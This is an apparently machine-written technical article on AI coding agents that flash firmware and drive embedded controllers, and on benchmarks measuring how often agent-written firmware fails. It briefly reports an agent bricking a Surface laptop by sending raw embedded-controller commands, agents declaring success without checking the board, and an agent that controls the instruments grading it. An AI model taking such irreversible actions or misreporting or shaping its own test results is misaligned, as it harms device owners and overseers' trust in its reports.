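# AI Coding Agents with Access to Firmware and Hardware Controllers

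## Firmware, controllers and coding agents: the background

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and reads the results, repeating these steps until it stops on its own. Developers first used these agents on ordinary software and now also use them on firmware, the software stored in a device's own memory that runs its hardware directly. *The Tireless Intern* (O'Flynn, 2026) describes using two widely used agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, for tasks ranging from generating firmware to testing code meant for particular hardware.

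An agent with suitable tools can load firmware it has written onto a circuit board, read what the board sends back and try again, often without anyone approving each step. Most mistakes waste a few minutes. Some brick the device, as engineers put it, meaning that its ordinary user has no way to start it.

The consequences of a mistake depend on the device. A development board is a bare, often cheap circuit board designed to be loaded with new firmware repeatedly. A PC contains controllers and start-up code that its owner rarely touches, and repairing them may mean opening the case or replacing the main board. Laboratory and industrial controllers run pumps, heaters and motors, so a wrong command can ruin the experiment or the machine as well as the controller.

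### The parts

Most of these devices are built around a microcontroller, a small computer on one chip, with a processor, memory and input/output pins. The pins connect to sensors, motors, lights and other chips. The firmware is stored in flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. Writing new firmware there is called flashing. When the power comes on, the chip usually first runs a bootloader, a short program that either starts the main firmware or accepts a replacement for it.

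A PC has a similar arrangement on a larger scale. Its boot firmware, the BIOS or UEFI, is the first code the machine runs when switched on, and it prepares the hardware before the operating system takes over. The PC also has an embedded controller, a microcontroller alongside the main processor that manages functions such as power, fans, keyboard or backlight. This controller is itself a complete computer, and the ChromiumOS version of its software, from the open-source project behind Google's Chromebooks, includes a small multitasking operating system. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the embedded controller on Microsoft's Surface devices supplies battery and temperature readings and sets the cooling mode, and on some models it also handles the keyboard and touchpad.

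Software controls all this hardware through registers, which are numbered locations in a chip whose bits set or report what the hardware does. Changing a register can start a fan or cut the power to a screen, unlike changing a variable in an ordinary program, which only changes a number in memory. The UEFI Forum's *ACPI Embedded Controller Interface Specification* defines the standard interface between a PC's operating system and its embedded controller. This interface gives each controller 256 such locations, one byte each.

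### Dimming a screen, layer by layer

When a user moves the brightness slider on a Linux laptop, a desktop program writes a whole number to a file called "brightness". This file is an interface to the kernel, the core of the operating system. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the number can range from 0 to a maximum that depends on the machine. The kernel then passes the number to a driver, the part of the operating system that operates one kind of hardware.

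On many PCs, the driver adjusts the backlight by running a method that the manufacturer wrote and stored with the boot firmware, instead of controlling the hardware directly. This method is part of the Advanced Configuration and Power Interface (ACPI) standard. The UEFI Forum's *ACPI Software Programming Model* describes how the operating system receives tables of the machine's devices together with methods for controlling them. The method that sets brightness is called `_BCM`. In an example from the Linux kernel documentation's *ACPI video extensions*, desktop programs see ten levels, 0 to 9, which correspond to ten values between 10 and 100 that the manufacturer has listed. A request for level 3 becomes a call to `_BCM` with the value 40. No desktop program's request can produce a value of 0 or 255, because neither is on the list.

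Windows works in much the same way. According to Microsoft's *Monitor Class Function Driver*, programs reach the monitor driver through a management interface. If the graphics driver has no brightness control of its own, the monitor driver uses the same ACPI methods, according to Microsoft's *Supporting brightness controls on integrated display panels*.

What happens below that point varies from model to model. Some laptops control the backlight from the graphics chip, and others pass the value to the embedded controller. Older ThinkPad laptops show the second kind in full, because the Linux driver for them wrote the controller's backlight register itself. In a patch to that driver, de Moraes Holschuh (2008), in *ACPI*, set out the register bit by bit:

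| Bits | Function |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Brightness level |
| 4 | Must be zero "to avoid problems" |
| 5 | 0: use a dimmer scale on battery; 1: do not |
| 6 and 7 | Unknown |

After the patch, the driver rejects any requested level below zero or above the model's maximum. It then takes a lock so that a second request cannot interfere, reads the register, and writes the new level back, leaving the top three bits unchanged.

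Suppose the register holds 00100111, which means level 7 with bit 5 on. To reach level 3, the driver writes 00100011. The version before the patch would have written 00000011. Both values dim the screen, but the older version also switched bit 5 off, which overrode the owner's BIOS setting to keep the screen bright on battery. The developers had not known that bit 5 did anything. De Moraes Holschuh did not know what bits 6 and 7 did either, and concluded only that software should leave them alone.

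Other designs keep more of this detail inside the controller. On some Chromebooks, the embedded controller sets the brightness by switching the light on and off very fast. The driver Yasak contributed for two such models (*pwm*) can change only the share of time the light is on. Baltieri's Linux kernel patch (*pwm*) goes further by having the driver request "display light" and letting the controller's firmware pick the right output. The operating system no longer needs to know which output that is, so it cannot choose the wrong one.

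### Going around the layers

A program with administrator rights can often skip all of this and write to the controller directly. Linux has a debugging option that allows it. LKDDb's *CONFIG_ACPI_EC_DEBUGFS* (2025) reproduces the option's help text, which warns that direct access can leave the controller in a state that an ordinary restart does not fix. The owner then has to switch the laptop off and remove the battery for a few seconds.

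A program that bypasses these layers loses the range check, the lock and the protection of neighbouring bits. It also loses the manufacturer's knowledge of which register does what, which is probably the greater loss. The same location may hold the brightness on one laptop and a charging limit on another. Developers can identify an unknown register by reading it. *ThinkPad ACPI Extras Driver*, in the Linux kernel documentation, suggests recording the controller's registers several times while only one thing changes, such as the battery's charge, and comparing the records. Writing values to see what happens may be quicker, but each wrong guess sends a command to some other part of the machine.

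Even two legitimate routes can conflict. The same maintainers tell users never to set brightness through the ThinkPad interface and the standard ACPI interface at the same time, because one may raise the level while the other lowers it, shortening the life of the lamps. They also leave fan control off by default for safety. A user must deliberately enable it, but a program that writes directly to the fan's register bypasses that setting.

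### The wires between chips

Three kinds of link carry most of the traffic between chips on a board. I2C connects many chips over two shared wires, and each chip has its own address. SPI typically uses four wires and runs faster than I2C, with a separate line to select each chip. UART is a serial link with one wire in each direction, and it usually carries the console, the stream of text in which a device reports what it is doing.

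Embedded controllers use I2C, SPI and serial links. The fourth generation of Surface devices connects its controller to the PC over I2C, and later generations use a serial link. I2C and SPI are the common choices on machines with Arm processors, according to Linaro, which develops software for Arm chips. For Chromebooks whose controller sets the screen brightness, the example configuration in the Linux kernel documentation's *PWM controlled by ChromeOS EC* sends the command over SPI. None of these links checks whether a message is dangerous, so if a program can send bytes over one, only the firmware at the other end can reject them.

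### Why undo is different

Version control, which keeps a history of programmers' files, makes most software mistakes easy to undo. If an agent ruins a program, one command restores an earlier version. The computer must still work to run that command, so a device that cannot start cannot repair itself this way.

How long a bad write lasts depends on where it lands. Many registers return to their starting values when they lose power, so switching the device off and on clears the mistake. A laptop's embedded controller can stay powered while the rest of the machine restarts, which is why the remedy above involves the battery. Flash memory keeps the mistake through restarts. If the write damages the bootloader or boot firmware, the device may have no working software left that can accept a good copy.

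The fault can also stay hidden for a while, because a controller may keep running from a copy in working memory after its stored firmware is corrupt. An agent that checks its work before a restart would then find the machine running normally. Claburn (2026), in *Microsoft has mostly repaired flaw in Surface hardware*, reports a researcher's account of a Surface laptop that failed in this way after an agent looking for the backlight control sent raw commands to its embedded controller.

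Undoing a change also requires a record of the earlier state, which hardware does not always provide. After the old ThinkPad driver had cleared the upper bits of the backlight register, the register no longer showed their previous values. Newer ThinkPads cannot report the real state of their indicator lights, and software that asks for it may get back the last value it wrote. An agent therefore cannot save the old value before a change, or confirm the change by reading the value afterwards. Sometimes a change cannot be undone even on a healthy machine. Microsoft tells owners of its Surface Laptop Ultra that they cannot uninstall or revert firmware updates, according to TechRadar's *The Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra releases a patch*.

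Repair then has to come from outside. A debug probe is an adapter that lets a computer load, halt and inspect the program on a chip, and it typically works even when the chip's own firmware doesn't. Chromebook developers have a debug board called Servo that does a similar job for a whole laptop. It gives access to the embedded controller's console and reset line, and can flash the controller even when the laptop does not respond. ChromiumOS developers describe Servo in an instruction file for coding agents, so an agent in that project starts with a known way to recover. An agent working on a shop-bought laptop usually has no such hardware attached.

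### Agents, harnesses and the Model Context Protocol

The model inside a coding agent produces only text. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it tools, runs the tool calls it writes and returns the results. The harness can also block a call. An agent's ability to affect a device therefore depends at least as much on its harness as on its model. For example, a model that cannot affect a chip from a chat window may be able to erase it if the harness lets the model run terminal commands.

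Many harnesses connect to tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). It separates the host, which is the application built around the model, from servers, which are programs that offer tools and information. A client inside the host connects to a server. An engineer who wants an agent to work with a circuit board might write a server with two tools, one for flashing the board and one for reading its console. Any agent that supports the protocol could then use both.

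MCP standardises how the two sides exchange messages, but it does not specify how much power a tool should have. One server might offer a tool that sets the brightness to a level from 0 to 9, and another might offer a tool that writes any byte to any register. Both would be valid MCP servers, but the second tool would bypass the layers that the first one uses.

### Three levels of access

An agent with the least access only suggests code. A person reads the code, compiles it and decides whether to load it onto a device. A tired engineer may still load faulty code, but the agent cannot load any itself.

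With more access, the agent runs commands on the development computer. It can edit files, compile the firmware and run tests, perhaps on an emulator, which is software that imitates a chip closely enough to run the same firmware file. Mistakes at this level mainly affect files, which version control or a backup can usually restore. An engineer at Bitcraze, which makes a small programmable drone called the Crazyflie, describes the drawback in *Embedded development with AI agents*. The agent could write code but could not see the hardware, so the engineer ended up testing by hand and pasting logs back to it.

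The remedy was to let the agent command the device directly. In trials with development boards, the engineer found that the agent needed at least to be able to flash firmware, read the console and reset the board. With those functions, it could work through its own errors almost alone. The later tool for the drone also lets the agent read and change the settings of the running firmware. At this level, a mistake affects the hardware immediately, and no file history records it.

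The second level is closer to the third than it looks. A single shell command can install new firmware on a development board connected by USB, and the development computer has its own embedded controller and boot firmware. Chromebooks have a program, `ectool`, that sends commands to the embedded controller from an ordinary command line. An engineer who gives an agent an unrestricted terminal with administrator rights, intending only to let it compile and test, may well have given it control of the hardware too.

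## How an agent writes, loads and tests firmware

An agent with access to a circuit board works in a cycle of writing code, loading it and checking the result. *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built on this cycle. The agents receive a plain-text description of a device, write firmware and tests for it, and, in the main version of the test, decide when to submit. The firmware runs on an emulated ESP32, a common microcontroller, while another program simulates the equipment the firmware controls, such as a tank that fills and drains.

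For each attempt, the researchers record whether the firmware failed its logic tests, failed to build, failed while running or made the device behave incorrectly. They record these failures separately because firmware that compiles and runs without an error message can still overfill the tank.

### One turn of the cycle

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What the agent cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
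| Read | Description of the wanted behaviour, datasheet, wiring | A plan | Whether the board matches its documents |
| Write | The plan and existing code | Code and configuration files | Whether the register values suit this chip |
| Cross-compile | Code and configuration | A firmware image, or error messages | What the image will do to the hardware |
| Flash | The image | A success or failure message | Whether the image contains the latest edit |
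| Reset | A reset command | A running program, usually | Why a silent board is silent |
| Observe | Console text and any measurements | A record of behaviour | Anything that no message or instrument reports |
| Diagnose | The record and the description | Another edit, or a decision to stop | Whether the fault is in the code or the wiring |

A datasheet is the manufacturer's document on a chip, including its registers and electrical limits. It does not show how the board is wired, such as which pin connects to a lamp. Without the datasheet, an agent relies on what its model learned in training. Bob Wei co-founded Embedder, which sells a coding agent for firmware. In *Launch HN*, posting as bobwei1 in August 2025, he complained that general agents confidently used registers that did not exist or functions from another family of chips.

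The settings that matter may also be outside the code. Zephyr, an open-source operating system for microcontrollers, describes the board's pins in separate files. In *Giving Claude Code a Logic Analyser*, Molloy (2026) recalls a teaching example in which an LED lights up when the program switches it off, because a setting in one of those files reverses the signal. Molloy expects an agent reading the code to get this wrong with complete confidence.

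The development computer and the board have different processors, so the agent cross-compiles, running a compiler on the computer to produce instructions for the microcontroller. The result is an image, the file that goes into flash memory. Compilers catch misspelled names and missing files, but they do not check what effect a number has when written to a register. *Texas Instruments grounds coding agents in silicon docs* (O'Shei, 2026) contrasts this with web development, where code that refers to an invented library fails at once. A wrong bit pattern in a control register can lock up an I2C bus without any warning from the compiler.

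Whether an agent can flash and reset a board without help depends on the board. Molloy's earlier projects used the Seeed XIAO, a €12 board whose reset button someone must press twice before each flash. For the agent, Molloy switched to Nordic Semiconductor's nRF52840 DK, which has a built-in debug probe and needs no button presses. The agent can then repeat the cycle without anyone at the bench, but this also means there may be nobody there who might notice something getting hot.

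After a reset, the board may send nothing. Embedded Computing Design's *Six Tips to Harden Z-Wave Firmware* (2026) describes one cause in smart-home devices. If the firmware switches on a timing crystal that isn't connected, the start-up code waits for it forever. The recommended fix is to limit the number of checks, for example to 1,000, and then report an error. Without this fix, the agent sees an empty console, which could equally mean a loose cable or the wrong serial port.

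Even a working console shows only the messages that the program's author chose to print. *EmbedGym* (2026) adds that a board on a desk usually has steady sensor readings and no one pressing its buttons, so faults that depend on input never appear in the log. Its simulator lets an agent press the buttons and change the readings.

Finally, the agent must decide whether to stop. If it wrote both the firmware and the tests, the same misreading of the description can end up in both, and the tests will pass even though the firmware is wrong. García-Carrasco and colleagues guard against this with a separate set of tests that the agents cannot read.

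### The drone at Bitcraze

The Bitcraze engineer's command-line tool for the Crazyflie drone can flash and reset the drone, read its console and change its settings. It can also stream the values of variables while the firmware runs.

A person would normally open an interactive program, connect to the drone by radio, and try things out, but agents handle such programs badly. The tool therefore starts a background process that keeps the radio connection open, and the agent sends it one command at a time. The engineer also wrote a skill, a file of instructions for building, flashing and debugging Crazyflie firmware that the agent reads when it needs them.

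In the engineer's example, Claude Code received a single request to add a variable that shows how much memory is free, build the firmware, flash it, and verify that the variable appears in the drone's list. It completed all four steps. According to the engineer, it writes simple functions like this largely in one attempt, and when it doesn't, it generally succeeds after repeated correction.

This is good evidence that an agent can complete the cycle but rather weak evidence about the quality of what it produces, because the example checks only that the variable exists. A variable that reported the wrong amount of memory would have passed. The engineer doesn't say how many attempts it took or describe any failure in detail, but treats mistakes as routine and says a human still needs to be involved. The engineer also believes the tool could let an agent get a new sensor board working, which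 would be a harder test because the wiring could be wrong as well as the code.

### A logic analyser on the bench

Molloy, a professor at Dublin City University, addressed a question the Bitcraze example leaves open: whether the hardware does what the agent reports. A firmware change has worked only if the edit reached the right file, the build used that file, the board is running that build, and the board behaves as intended. A developer checks most of these almost without thinking, by watching the editor, the build log and the light on the board. An agent will report success as soon as the edit is done, unless its harness makes it check the rest.

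Molloy's harness, published in October 2026, connects the board's pins to an Analog Discovery, a small instrument that can work as a logic analyser. A logic analyser records when each of several wires switches between high and low. A script turns the recordings into numbers that the agent can read. The rest is a handful of text files:

- a description of the board, the wiring and the rules;
- scripts that build and flash the same way every time;
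- the expected measurements, written down before anyone measures;
- a program that checks whether the right firmware is on the board and whether it meets those expectations;
- a list of commands that the agent may run freely, must ask about or must never run.

The harness also runs a script whenever the agent tries to finish. The script blocks the agent from finishing if it has built firmware but not measured it.

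In one evening, the measurements revealed two incorrect builds, in which the agent's changes had not had the intended effect. They also revealed a voltage reading that looked realistic but was clipped because the true value was outside the measurement range, and a 10-microsecond delay in the board's response to a button, which Molloy says nobody would find by reading the source code. One evening on one bench is too little to estimate a failure rate, but a careful review of the intended code would have missed both bad builds, because the fault lay in getting the changes onto the board.

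Manufacturers of test equipment now sell similar connections. Saleae's *Talk to your logic analyzer* offers an MCP server through which Claude or Codex can start recordings and decode bus traffic. In *Active Firmware Tools Launches Active-Pro Ultra USB 3.0 Debugger with AI Assist*, Cox (2026) reports an instrument with more than 40 functions for agents. Some of these drive voltages out to the board, so a harness should probably treat them like flashing. According to Zephyr Project's *You merged my sister's PR*, Nordic engineer Wojciech Bober used a cheaper approach, pointing a webcam at a new display while Claude Code got it working.

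Measurement helps only if the agent does not control whether its work passes. *LoopHIL* (2026) makes this point about a radio bench, where an agent that operates the instruments also produces the measurements used to grade it.

### One wrong bit

Suppose an agent writes firmware to measure a battery's voltage on the nRF52840, the chip on Molloy's board. The chip's analogue-to-digital converter turns the voltage on a pin into a number from 0 to 4,095. It compares the voltage with an internal reference of 0.6 volts, and scales the input down beforehand so that it can measure higher voltages. The scaling factor is the gain:

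result = voltage × gain ÷ 0.6 × 4,096

Bits 8 to 10 of a configuration register select the gain. This program should set the register to 0x00020000, which leaves those bits at 000 and selects a gain of one-sixth and a range of 0 to 3.6 volts. The agent instead writes 0x00020200, which turns on bit 9 and changes the gain to one-quarter and the range to 0 to 2.4 volts. The rest of the program still converts results to volts as if the range were 0 to 3.6 volts.

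| Register value | Gain | Result for a 1.50 V battery | Voltage on the console | Result for 3.00 V | Voltage on the console |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0x00020000 | 1/6 | 1,707 | 1.50 V | 3,413 | 3.00 V |
| 0x00020200 | 1/4 | 2,560 | 2.25 V | 4,095 (the maximum) | 3.60 V |

The code compiles because both values are valid and a gain of one-quarter is a legitimate choice. If the agent reads the register back, it gets the number it wrote. The console shows a steady 2.25 volts, which is plausible for a battery, but a voltmeter on the pin shows 1.50 volts and exposes the fault. Nordic Semiconductor's *Exercise 2 interfacing with ADC using nrfx driver and software timers* has students connect a battery to the converter's input. The same setup would give an agent a known voltage to compare with its result.

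One measurement may not be enough. An agent that sees 2.25 where it expected 1.50 could try to fix the program by multiplying every result by two-thirds. The 1.50-volt battery would then read correctly, but at 3.00 volts the converter has already reached its maximum, so the program would report 2.40 volts. Measuring a second known voltage near the top of the range reveals this error and indicates that the problem is in the range setting rather than the arithmetic.

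The agent might make this mistake even without writing to the register directly. In a related exercise, Nordic Semiconductor puts the converter's settings in a configuration file for the board, separate from the code that prints the voltage.

### Where the agent gets its facts about a chip

Vendors' main remedy for invented registers is retrieval. A program splits the manuals into passages and indexes them by meaning. When the agent sends a query, the program adds the closest passages to the text that the model reads. According to the Swedish trade magazine Elektroniktidningen, Embedder does this with public documents from ST, Espressif, Nordic, NXP, Infineon and others, and selects only the relevant chapter because whole manuals would overwhelm the model's context window.

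Chip makers have begun to offer the same service. In June 2026, Nordic released MCP servers for developers' existing assistants. Nordic Semiconductor's *Bringing AI-assisted development to nRF Connect SDK and nRF Cloud* describes a search tool for the company's documentation, a guide to writing and reviewing code, and a script for reading and writing over the serial link. CNX Software's *Nordic adds AI-assisted development to the nRF Connect SDK and nRF Cloud* (2026) calls the product a specialised model trained on Nordic's documents, but the model is still Claude or whatever else the developer uses, so it can still answer from memory when it does not search. A companion server gives the assistant read-only access to logs and crash records from devices that customers already have.

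According to O'Shei, Texas Instruments is adding agents to its development software, Code Composer Studio, and giving them access to its manuals and driver libraries. O'Shei thinks this addresses the main way agent-written firmware fails, if searching this material stops the model from guessing, but also wants a way to send test bench results back to the model, since some chip faults aren't in any manual.

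Retrieval has known weaknesses. When Embedder launched, one engineer replied that agents still invented details even when given the documentation. Ethan Gibbs, the other founder, answered that the product makes the model plan first and cite a document for what it writes. Another engineer warned that manufacturers describe registers in radically different ways, and recommended files that list every register and bit in a fixed format. An agent can produce such a list itself. Slashdot's *Adafruit Successfully Automates Arduino Development Using 'Claude Code' LLM* reports that the electronics company Adafruit had Claude Code convert a datasheet to text and derive a register map from it. The map needs a careful check against the original datasheet, because any error in it would pass into all the code that relies on it.

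To avoid the wrong gain in the battery example, the agent needed to know what the rest of the program assumed and what voltages to expect. Even a perfect manual would not have been enough, because the manual lists one-quarter as a valid setting. Notes from experienced engineers can supply some of the missing knowledge, such as the order in which to start a chip's parts or how to handle its errors. ETN's *Agenttinen tekoäly ei vielä ymmärrä rautaa*, a Finnish trade article on the IoT-SkillsBench benchmark, reports that such notes markedly improved agents' results on 42 tasks with real boards. The skill file at Bitcraze is a small example of this approach.

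### Agents that operate a debug probe

A debug probe gives an agent information that console messages don't contain, such as which instruction the processor has reached. In the case of the missing crystal, the console stays empty, but the probe shows that the processor is stuck in the loop that waits for the crystal.

The agent flashes Molloy's board through a probe from SEGGER, a German maker of debugging tools. In *Turning Claude Code Sessions into HTML Replays*, the independent engineer es617 lists MCP servers for a serial console, Bluetooth and a debug probe, and reports using the same ones with Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot and the Cursor editor. The probe server lets an agent write to flash memory and set breakpoints, which stop the program at a chosen line. Halting the processor does not necessarily stop the machine around it, so a motor may keep running at its last setting while the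 agent inspects the code.

Embedder sells this kind of access as a finished product. Its founders say that for harder faults it starts a separate debugging agent, which steps through the program using a debug server on the developer's computer or elsewhere. A commenter on the launch post published what appears to be the product's instructions to its model. They require the model to confirm a part's pins, voltage and start-up sequence from the datasheet before writing any code, never to put hardware at risk, and to run the debugger only once before handing the work to the user. These rules are sensible, but the model can break them unless the harness also enforces them.

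Embedder (2026) has since connected its agent to the Joulescope, an instrument that measures how much energy a device uses. The agent changes the firmware, flashes the board and measures again. The company says the agent keeps a change that saves power, tries something else when one doesn't, and continues until the device meets its power budget. The announcement gives no success rate. A developer would also need to test the device's other functions, because a change can save power by breaking one of them, for example by skipping half the sensor readings.

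### What experienced engineers report

O'Flynn likens the agent to a tireless intern and finds that it speeds up embedded work, including web interfaces. Other engineers also describe getting plenty of quick work that someone senior has to check. In *AI as a pair programmer for embedded*, blckmn (2026), who writes low-level code of the kind that flies drones, finds agents clearly useful every day for writing repetitive code and outlining new drivers. blckmn also warns that agents will describe with total confidence a register that does not exist.

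Some complaints are older and may be due in large part to the models of the time. In the discussion of Embedder's launch in 2025, one engineer called the leading models hardly usable for embedded work because their code looked so good that its errors were extremely hard to find. Another engineer, with long experience in the field, was already happily using Claude Code to start up new boards and said it worked well because he gave it the right documents.

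Engineers agree more closely about who should be responsible for the result. In June 2026, a contributor to *Using Claude Code for embedded work*, a thread on an electronics forum, was willing to use an agent but not to sign off 3,000 lines of its code unread. Nordic also wants an experienced developer to monitor and validate the process, and Gibbs told Elektroniktidningen that Embedder does not claim its customers can stop reading their code. *Zephyr coding with AI* (2026), from ESP32 maker Espressif, suggests that engineers' time will shift to writing clear specifications, limiting what the agent may change, using version control, and gathering evidence from the bench.

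## How often agent-written firmware fails

Firmware that compiles still fails fairly often when it runs. In *EmbedGym*, the largest of the recent tests, agents guided only by a compiler produced code that compiled in 99.7% of runs, but 19.9% of the resulting firmware behaved wrongly.

The researchers built 598 tasks from 117 descriptions, adapting most of the descriptions to six combinations of board and programming framework. A typical task is to write firmware that reads a temperature sensor, shows the value on a display and lights a warning lamp. A hidden test changes the temperature or presses a button at set times, then checks the display, the lamp and the console. The firmware passes only if every check succeeds. Eight models attempted each task at each of three levels of feedback, for a total of 14,352 graded runs.

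With compiler feedback alone, failure rates ranged from 6.7% for the best model to 39.0% for the weakest. Results also varied by framework. Arduino, which is popular with hobbyists, hides most of the hardware's details. Compared with Arduino, average pass rates were 9.2 percentage points lower on ESP-IDF, the ESP32 maker's own framework, and 12.3 points lower on Zephyr. Two of the weaker models failed 73% of the Zephyr tasks.

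### A sensor stuck in the wrong mode

One task in EmbedGym uses an optical sensor that can measure ultraviolet or ordinary light, but not both at once. The firmware has to switch between the two modes every second and report both readings. The agent's first version wrote the wrong control bit when switching to ultraviolet, so the sensor stayed in ordinary-light mode and the ultraviolet reading was always zero.

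The code compiled without errors, and an agent with only a compiler submitted it. An agent that could also run the firmware saw the console repeatedly print an ultraviolet reading of 0 and an ordinary-light reading of 45,000. Those numbers look right for a sensor indoors, where there is little ultraviolet light, so the agent concluded that the code worked.

With full access to the emulator, the agent set the simulated ultraviolet level to 1,500 and the ordinary light to 49,380. Two seconds later the console showed the new ordinary-light value, but the ultraviolet reading was still 0. The agent worked out that the sensor had never changed mode, corrected the bit, and confirmed a reading of 1,500 before submitting.

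### Why console output barely helped

Letting agents read the console raised the overall pass rate only from 79.9% to 80.8%. With the console, agents passed 7.1% of all tasks after failing them with the compiler alone, but failed 6.1% after passing them with the compiler alone. The researchers attribute these losses to idle readings that misled the agents. Some of the gains and losses are probably due to chance, because agents started each task afresh at each level of access.

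Letting agents change the inputs and inspect the components raised the pass rate to 89.1%. Every model improved, by 4.9 to 14.7 points. The gain depended on the kind of input. The figures below cover runs that failed with compiler feedback alone and show how many of those tasks the agents passed with more feedback.

| Input to the device | Passed with console output | Passed when the agent could change inputs |
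|---|---|---|
| Analogue voltage, such as a knob | 29% | 83% |
| Button or typed command | 34% | 63% |
| Sensor on a bus such as I2C | 43% | 64% |
| Messages over a network | 21% | 27% |

A reversed threshold, or a wrong scale like the one in the battery example, can go unnoticed when the input stays constant. Network tasks gained least because exchanging messages already produces informative logs.

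More time did not make up for missing feedback. In the 30 steps after the first successful build, pass rates rose by 4.5 points with the compiler alone, 9.5 with console output and 18.2 with full interaction. GPT-6 Luna with full interaction reached 89.0%, about the same as Grok 4.6 with only a compiler, and cost roughly a thirtieth as much per task.

About one run in nine still failed with full interaction, and rarely because the agent had skipped testing. In 43.1% of the 501 failures examined, the agent overlooked a fault that was visible in its own test output. In another 34.9%, it tested only normal inputs and never tried the case that failed. Most of the rest ran out of steps or money. A good test bench removes many faults, but the agent still has to choose the right tests and read the results correctly.

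### Emulator grades and real boards

All these grades come from emulated chips, so the researchers checked a sample on hardware. For each of 30 tasks, they took one firmware file that had passed and one that had failed, wired up the circuits, and ran the files on real boards. The results matched the emulator's for 59 of the 60 files (98.3%).

The exception was a compass program that read only two of the sensor's three axes. According to the datasheet, the sensor holds its old values until the firmware has read all three. The emulator did the same, so the heading froze and the program failed. The real board used a compatible copy of the sensor that did not have this restriction, so the faulty program appeared to work there.

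Firmware that passes in the emulator but fails on a board would be the more worrying error. The researchers found no such cases among the 30 passing files, but with a sample of that size, the true rate could still be up to about 10%. They also checked only the behaviour that the tests examine.

### High scores from weak checks

Earlier papers reported higher success rates than EmbedGym did, partly because they used easier checks. *AutoEmbed* (Yang, Li and colleagues) describes a system that finds code libraries, then writes, compiles, flashes and debugs firmware. *EmbedGenius* (2024), which apparently describes an earlier version of the same system, reports completion rates of 93.3% on simple tasks and 80.2% on challenging ones.

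In EmbedGym's tests on its own Arduino tasks, AutoEmbed averaged 67%, 76% and 82% with three different models. AutoEmbed judges firmware partly by printed messages that the model itself wrote into the code. Depending on the board, 24.9% to 37.6% of the firmware that passed this check failed the hidden tests. The failure rate was slightly higher for firmware that compiled, at 29.0% to 38.7%.

EmbedAgent, another earlier system, did better, averaging 77%, 83% and 90% with the same three models after one round of repairs to compiler errors. A general-purpose agent with full access to EmbedGym reached 90%, 99% and 97%. This comparison somewhat favours EmbedGym, because its agent could practise in the emulator that later graded it and the other two systems could not. With only a compiler, the same general-purpose agent still beat both earlier systems on average, with 81%, 95% and 94%.

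### Pumps, heaters and interlocks

The benchmark by García-Carrasco and colleagues is smaller but more closely resembles work on machines that faulty firmware could damage. Its five tasks involve controlling simulated equipment, and each includes rules for what to do when something goes wrong.

The simplest is the tank. The firmware must switch the pump on when the level falls below 30, switch it off above 80, and leave it as it was in between. Suppose the level reads 25, the pump starts, and the sensor then stops sending. Firmware that uses only the last reading will keep pumping until the tank overflows. To pass, the firmware must switch the pump off once the last reading is more than 1,000 milliseconds old.

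The other tasks add further rules:

- A heated chamber keeps warming for a while after the heater goes off, so the firmware has to switch off early to stay below 56 °C.
- A pressure vessel must keep its vent open until the firmware has valid readings from both the pressure sensor and the door. An open door overrides everything else, and the compressor must never run while the vent is open.
- A mixing tank must not heat when the liquid is too low.
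- A filter tank works through a sequence of filtering, settling and draining, and must start again if the water turns cloudy partway through.

Seven models attempted each task three times under four feedback conditions, for 420 runs in total. Two were OpenAI models and five were versions of the open-weight Qwen3.5, small enough to run on a single graphics card. The table gives passes out of 15 for each model.

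| Model | One attempt, no testing tools | Own tests, then submit | Told only pass or fail | Told what failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 8 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All models, out of 105 | 37 | 39 | 48 | 56 |

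The overall pass rate was 43%, but that figure depends mostly on how many weak models the study included. GPT-5.4, already an older model, passed 56 of its 60 runs. Comparing the conditions is more informative. Letting agents write and run their own tests added two passes over a single blind attempt, while telling them what had failed added 19. With 15 runs per cell, small differences between models mean little.

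García-Carrasco and colleagues explain how an agent's own tests can mislead it. In the tank task, an agent may check that the pump starts when the level is low and stops when it is high, see both tests pass, and submit. The agent has still missed the rule for the middle of the range and the exact response to a timeout.

The researchers don't count how many runs broke each safety rule, but they report failures by task and stage, which gives some indication. When agents relied on their own tests, GPT-5.4 mini's code for the mixing tank passed the logic tests but failed every time when it ran the simulated tank. A failure at that stage can mean a wrong command, mishandled timing, a stale reading or a broken safety rule. The strongest Qwen model failed the pressure vessel in one of three attempts. Only GPT-5.4 completed the filter sequence in this condition, in two of three attempts.

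*RealEmbedBench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in a much larger set of 5,142 code samples. Engineers often design a controller as a state machine, in which the device is always in one named state, such as filtering or draining, and moves to another when something happens. The six models tested could describe such a design reasonably well as a diagram but were clearly worse at turning it into working code. An engineer who has approved an agent's plan therefore still hasn't checked the code, which is more likely to be wrong. The models also had difficulty moving code between embedded operating systems, with an average pass rate of about 17% in the hardest direction, from Harmony to RT-Thread.

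### Notes from experienced engineers

All the IoT-SkillsBench results come from tests on real boards. In *Skilled AI Agents for Embedded and IoT Systems Development*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a set of 42 tasks on each of three boards. The tasks involved 23 kinds of attached parts, such as sensors and displays. The model wrote each program in one pass, with no chance to test or correct it. A person then flashed the firmware and watched what the board did, which took a total of about 100 hours.

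The researchers compared the model working alone, with notes that another model had written from memory, and with short notes by experienced engineers. These are the results of the first attempts, with 126 in each row:

| Notes | Did not compile or load | Ran but behaved wrongly | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 28 | 87 (69%) |
| Written by a model | 7 | 35 | 84 (67%) |
| Written by engineers | 0 | 6 | 120 (95%) |

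Without notes, 28 (24%) of the 115 programs that compiled and loaded behaved wrongly. That is close to EmbedGym's 19.9%, even though the model and tasks were different and the boards were real.

The model-written notes reduced build failures but increased wrong behaviour. Li and colleagues suggest that the notes reinforced false assumptions about particular boards. If so, the notes made matters slightly worse in practice, because faulty firmware that builds is loaded onto the board, whereas a build failure stops the process before that point.

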